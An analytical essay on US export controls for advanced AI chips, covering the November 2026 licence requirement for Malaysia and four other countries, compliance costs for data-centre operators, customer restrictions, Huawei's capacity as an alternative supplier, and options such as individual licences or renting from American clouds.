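No reliable figure exists for the full cost of becoming an approved data-centre operator, because no operator is known to have joined the programme. Guards, outside assessors and compliance staff would have been the obvious expenses. For some companies, lost business would have cost more. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) advised companies in the Diffusion Rule's middle group that they would often have to abandon ties to China and other arms-embargoed countries, at least in AI.

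Companies seeking approval would also have had to look for problems they might have preferred not to find. Under the "high probability" standard, a company counts as knowing something if it is aware that it is very likely true. Hughes Hubbard & Reed read the ban on military ties as covering the armed forces of any country. On that reading, a Malaysian company doing research for Malaysia's own army could have failed to qualify. In return, an approved company could have received far more chips than the ordinary limit for its whole country.

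Fixed costs like these weigh more heavily on small buyers. Suppose that qualifying costs $5 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that each H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server cost. Qualifying would then add 0.6 per cent to the cost of an order for 20,000 chips and 12.5 per cent to the cost of an order for 1,000.

The Diffusion Rule partly made up for this by exempting small orders. BIS removed that exemption in November 2026 with the rest of the rule, and the new requirement for the five countries appears to have no similar exemption. A Malaysian university that wants one server with eight H100s may therefore need a licence, just as a company ordering thousands does.

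### The advantage of an American headquarters

In Malaysia, a company's nationality now affects its access to AI chips more than its size does. According to The Rakyat Post, Malaysian officials said in late November that the country's AI investments remained on track because the large American cloud companies were exempt from the licence requirement. Shares in the Malaysian operator YTL Power fell by 10.4 per cent on 26 November, as news of the shipment halt spread.

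Malaysia as a whole may lose much less than its own operators do. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that data-centre construction contracts reached a record RM18.2 billion ($4.4 billion) in 2026. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect little harm to the builders they follow, whose clients are mostly American companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They also expect demand to shift towards American customers and operators without Chinese links.

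Local firms would then still do the construction work and sell the electricity, but American companies would own more of the computing power. That may be acceptable to a government that mainly wants jobs, but it is a poor result for one that wants its own cloud industry.

Investment totals can overstate what is at stake. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in Malaysia's data centres since 2021 at nearly $100 billion, but the government's similar figure of RM385.7 billion counts approved projects, and only 55 of the 117 approved data centres were operating in November. Some of those 55 do ordinary cloud work that doesn't need advanced AI chips.

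### Moving chips and changing customers

The Data Center VEU programme tied chips to approved sites. The November rule also restricts customers, and it does so for all three companies in the example. If the Japanese company puts its 20,000 H100s in one data centre, it can rent only about 760 of them, or 3.8 per cent, to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent before it needs permission. Those customers can include European firms such as Sweden's Volvo Cars, which belongs to China's Geely.

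Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to write contracts that forbid resale to restricted companies and let them audit, suspend or drop a customer. It also advises them to keep a running total of the computing power that each corporate group uses across linked sites. For now, a customer that finds these terms intrusive can rent from a data centre inside the United States, where the rule does not apply.

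Katten suggests that lenders make export-control breaches a possible event of default in loan agreements, so an operator that took on the wrong customer could lose its financing as well as its chip supply. The Free Press Journal reports that some bankers have stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a plan by Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company, to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

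### Disclosure and dependence

An applicant under the October 2024 programme had to show four American departments its customer list, its network design and its "technology roadmap" (Federal Register, 2024). A foreign operator's rivals, many of the largest of them American, would find this information very useful. US law generally keeps licensing information confidential, which should protect an applicant from competitors, but does less to reassure a foreign government that American trade negotiators will never see it.

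The programme exempted names that the law protected, but this might not have covered an ordinary confidentiality clause, so an operator might have had to ask each customer for permission. Malaysia faces the same problem with its planned disclosure law. Royce Tan, the MBSB Research analyst, told The Straits Times that the authorities should first set up a secure and confidential way for operators to report.

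American-owned buyers in the five countries have less to disclose. As National Law Review explains, their suppliers' monthly reports cover the equipment and the parties to the sale, which is less sensitive than a cloud company's full customer list.

Buyers also risk losing permission, as the Korean chipmakers in China did. Even the Japanese company has no guarantee of keeping it, because the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting one other senior official. BIS plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. The Vanguard USA reports that BIS's possible responses include import restrictions, which could hurt exporters in those countries outside the chip industry.

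### What the United States pays

Officials now have to review every application from the five countries, often for companies that BIS has never dealt with. The same limited staff must also handle data centres that want to keep serving Chinese customers before the February deadline. Unless BIS gets more people, a surge of routine orders will leave its staff less time for suspicious ones.

Governments also bargain over valuable approvals. The UAE offered matching investment in the United States alongside security commitments. In July 2025, Malaysia introduced permits for moving American AI chips. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* says this "effectively makes Malaysia an extension of US export controls". Sixteen months later, BIS named Malaysia as a diversion risk.

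Other governments comparing the two may conclude that money works better than enforcement, even though the comparison is not entirely fair. Malaysia's permits did not restrict rentals to Chinese companies, and its trade ministry said in June 2025 that data centres were free to make their own leasing decisions under Malaysian law. American officials who find a weakness in a buyer's security will also find it harder to object if billions of dollars depend on approval.

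Lost sales are hard to measure. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72 per cent more than a year earlier. That figure overstates the sales the rule puts at risk, because the subsidiary also records some sales to Taiwan and China, and American cloud companies in the region can still buy. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can probably find another buyer for servers it withholds from a Malaysian company.

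Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). This argument is stronger over several years, because customers who cannot rely on deliveries may design their next data centres around other suppliers. An analyst at RHB Investment Bank expects some cloud providers to diversify in this way. They would still need a licence to buy AMD's advanced chips, though, because the EAR cover those too.

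### Whether Huawei could fill the order

A buyer that wants to avoid American licensing needs a Chinese supplier, and evidence suggests that in 2025 it would have had to wait for chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. The Ascend 910C has about four-fifths of the H100's computing power on paper, so matching one order for 20,000 H100s would have taken about 25,000 910Cs, an eighth of Kessler's maximum for the year.

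Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but Huawei's known efforts to sell abroad were small enough to support his claim. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the company had offered a few thousand older Ascend chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. In May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

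Huawei planned to increase production of the 910C to about 600,000 in 2026, according to a September 2025 Bloomberg report. An order of 25,000 would take up only about 4 per cent of that total. Huawei may miss the target, however, because the chips need high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricts.

The evidence from 2026 is less direct. The Free Press Journal reported in November that China's leading AI developers still relied heavily on Nvidia's processors, especially for the early stages of training. The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report that Chinese companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres before the new rule arrived. They would have had much less reason to do so if Huawei could supply enough chips of similar quality at home.

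The November rule may reduce how many chips Huawei can export in the short term. Chinese companies that lose access to rented Nvidia chips will want more of Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei will find it hard to put foreign customers first. But the extra orders will also help pay for new capacity, which could leave more chips for export later.

Buyers also have a legal reason to hesitate, since BIS has warned that using Ascend chips may violate the EAR. The three companies in the example therefore probably could not have replaced their whole orders with Chinese chips. A ministry that needs a few hundred processors to run trained models has more choice. It is hard to predict from today's shortages who will be able to supply a large data centre due to open in 2030.

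### Licences, open sale and American clouds

Advance approval suits a company that buys often and whose customers change slowly. Three other arrangements give some buyers more freedom:

| Arrangement | Buyers with most to gain | Main disadvantage for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Individual licences | Companies with one or two large orders | A new wait for each further order |
| Sale without a licence, with limits on end use | Companies with few Chinese customers | Continuing checks on customers |
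| Renting from an American-run cloud | Start-ups, universities and firms with uneven demand | Less control over the machines and data |

With an individual licence, a buyer does not have to open its whole business to inspection for one purchase. The committee took about four months to approve the first validated end users in 2007, while an average licence in 2023 took a little over a month. On those rough figures, validated end-user approval would begin to save waiting time at about the fourth order. Licences for large numbers of AI chips probably take longer than average, so approval would save time after fewer orders.

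The Japanese company already has the second arrangement. Katten confirms that data centres outside the restricted countries and the five named countries may keep buying American hardware for ordinary customers. This is the most flexible way to own chips, and Malaysian companies had it too until November 2026, but officials may learn about a bad customer only after the chips have arrived.

Renting from an American cloud avoids shipping chips to the partner. A Malaysian bank can rent processors in the United States without an export licence and stop when it no longer needs them. But renting 20,000 H100s constantly at $2 an hour each costs about $350 million a year, so in a little over two years the rent would exceed the $800 million needed to buy them, not counting the buyer's spending on electricity and staff.

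A tenant can also lose access faster than an owner, whose installed chips keep running even if the supplier stops selling to it. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. The dispute concerned email and office software, but a cloud company can close an account for AI computing just as quickly.

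Renting is a poor substitute for the Malaysian company in the example. Its business is owning chips and selling computing power, so if it rented instead, it would become a reseller for an American competitor.

### Restrictions that serve a purpose

Defenders of the controls can reply that some inflexibility is deliberate. BIS cannot keep computing power from the Chinese military while letting operators rent it to anyone. Fixed locations, customer lists and the threat of losing future supply help it enforce the controls. On this view, a company that finds the conditions too expensive can buy fewer chips or use someone else's.

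This argument is a good defence of limits on customers and location, and of some disclosure. It does not justify the repeated changes that made it hard for honest buyers to plan, or the shipment halt in South-East Asia to the extent that missing instructions caused it. It only partly justifies the preference for American companies, which makes punishment easier but does not reward good security.

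BIS could reduce these burdens without loosening its restrictions on Chinese users. It could publish application instructions before a requirement takes effect and let existing orders go ahead after a check on the buyer. It could also give companies in the five countries a decision date, which applicants to the UAE's approved list already have.
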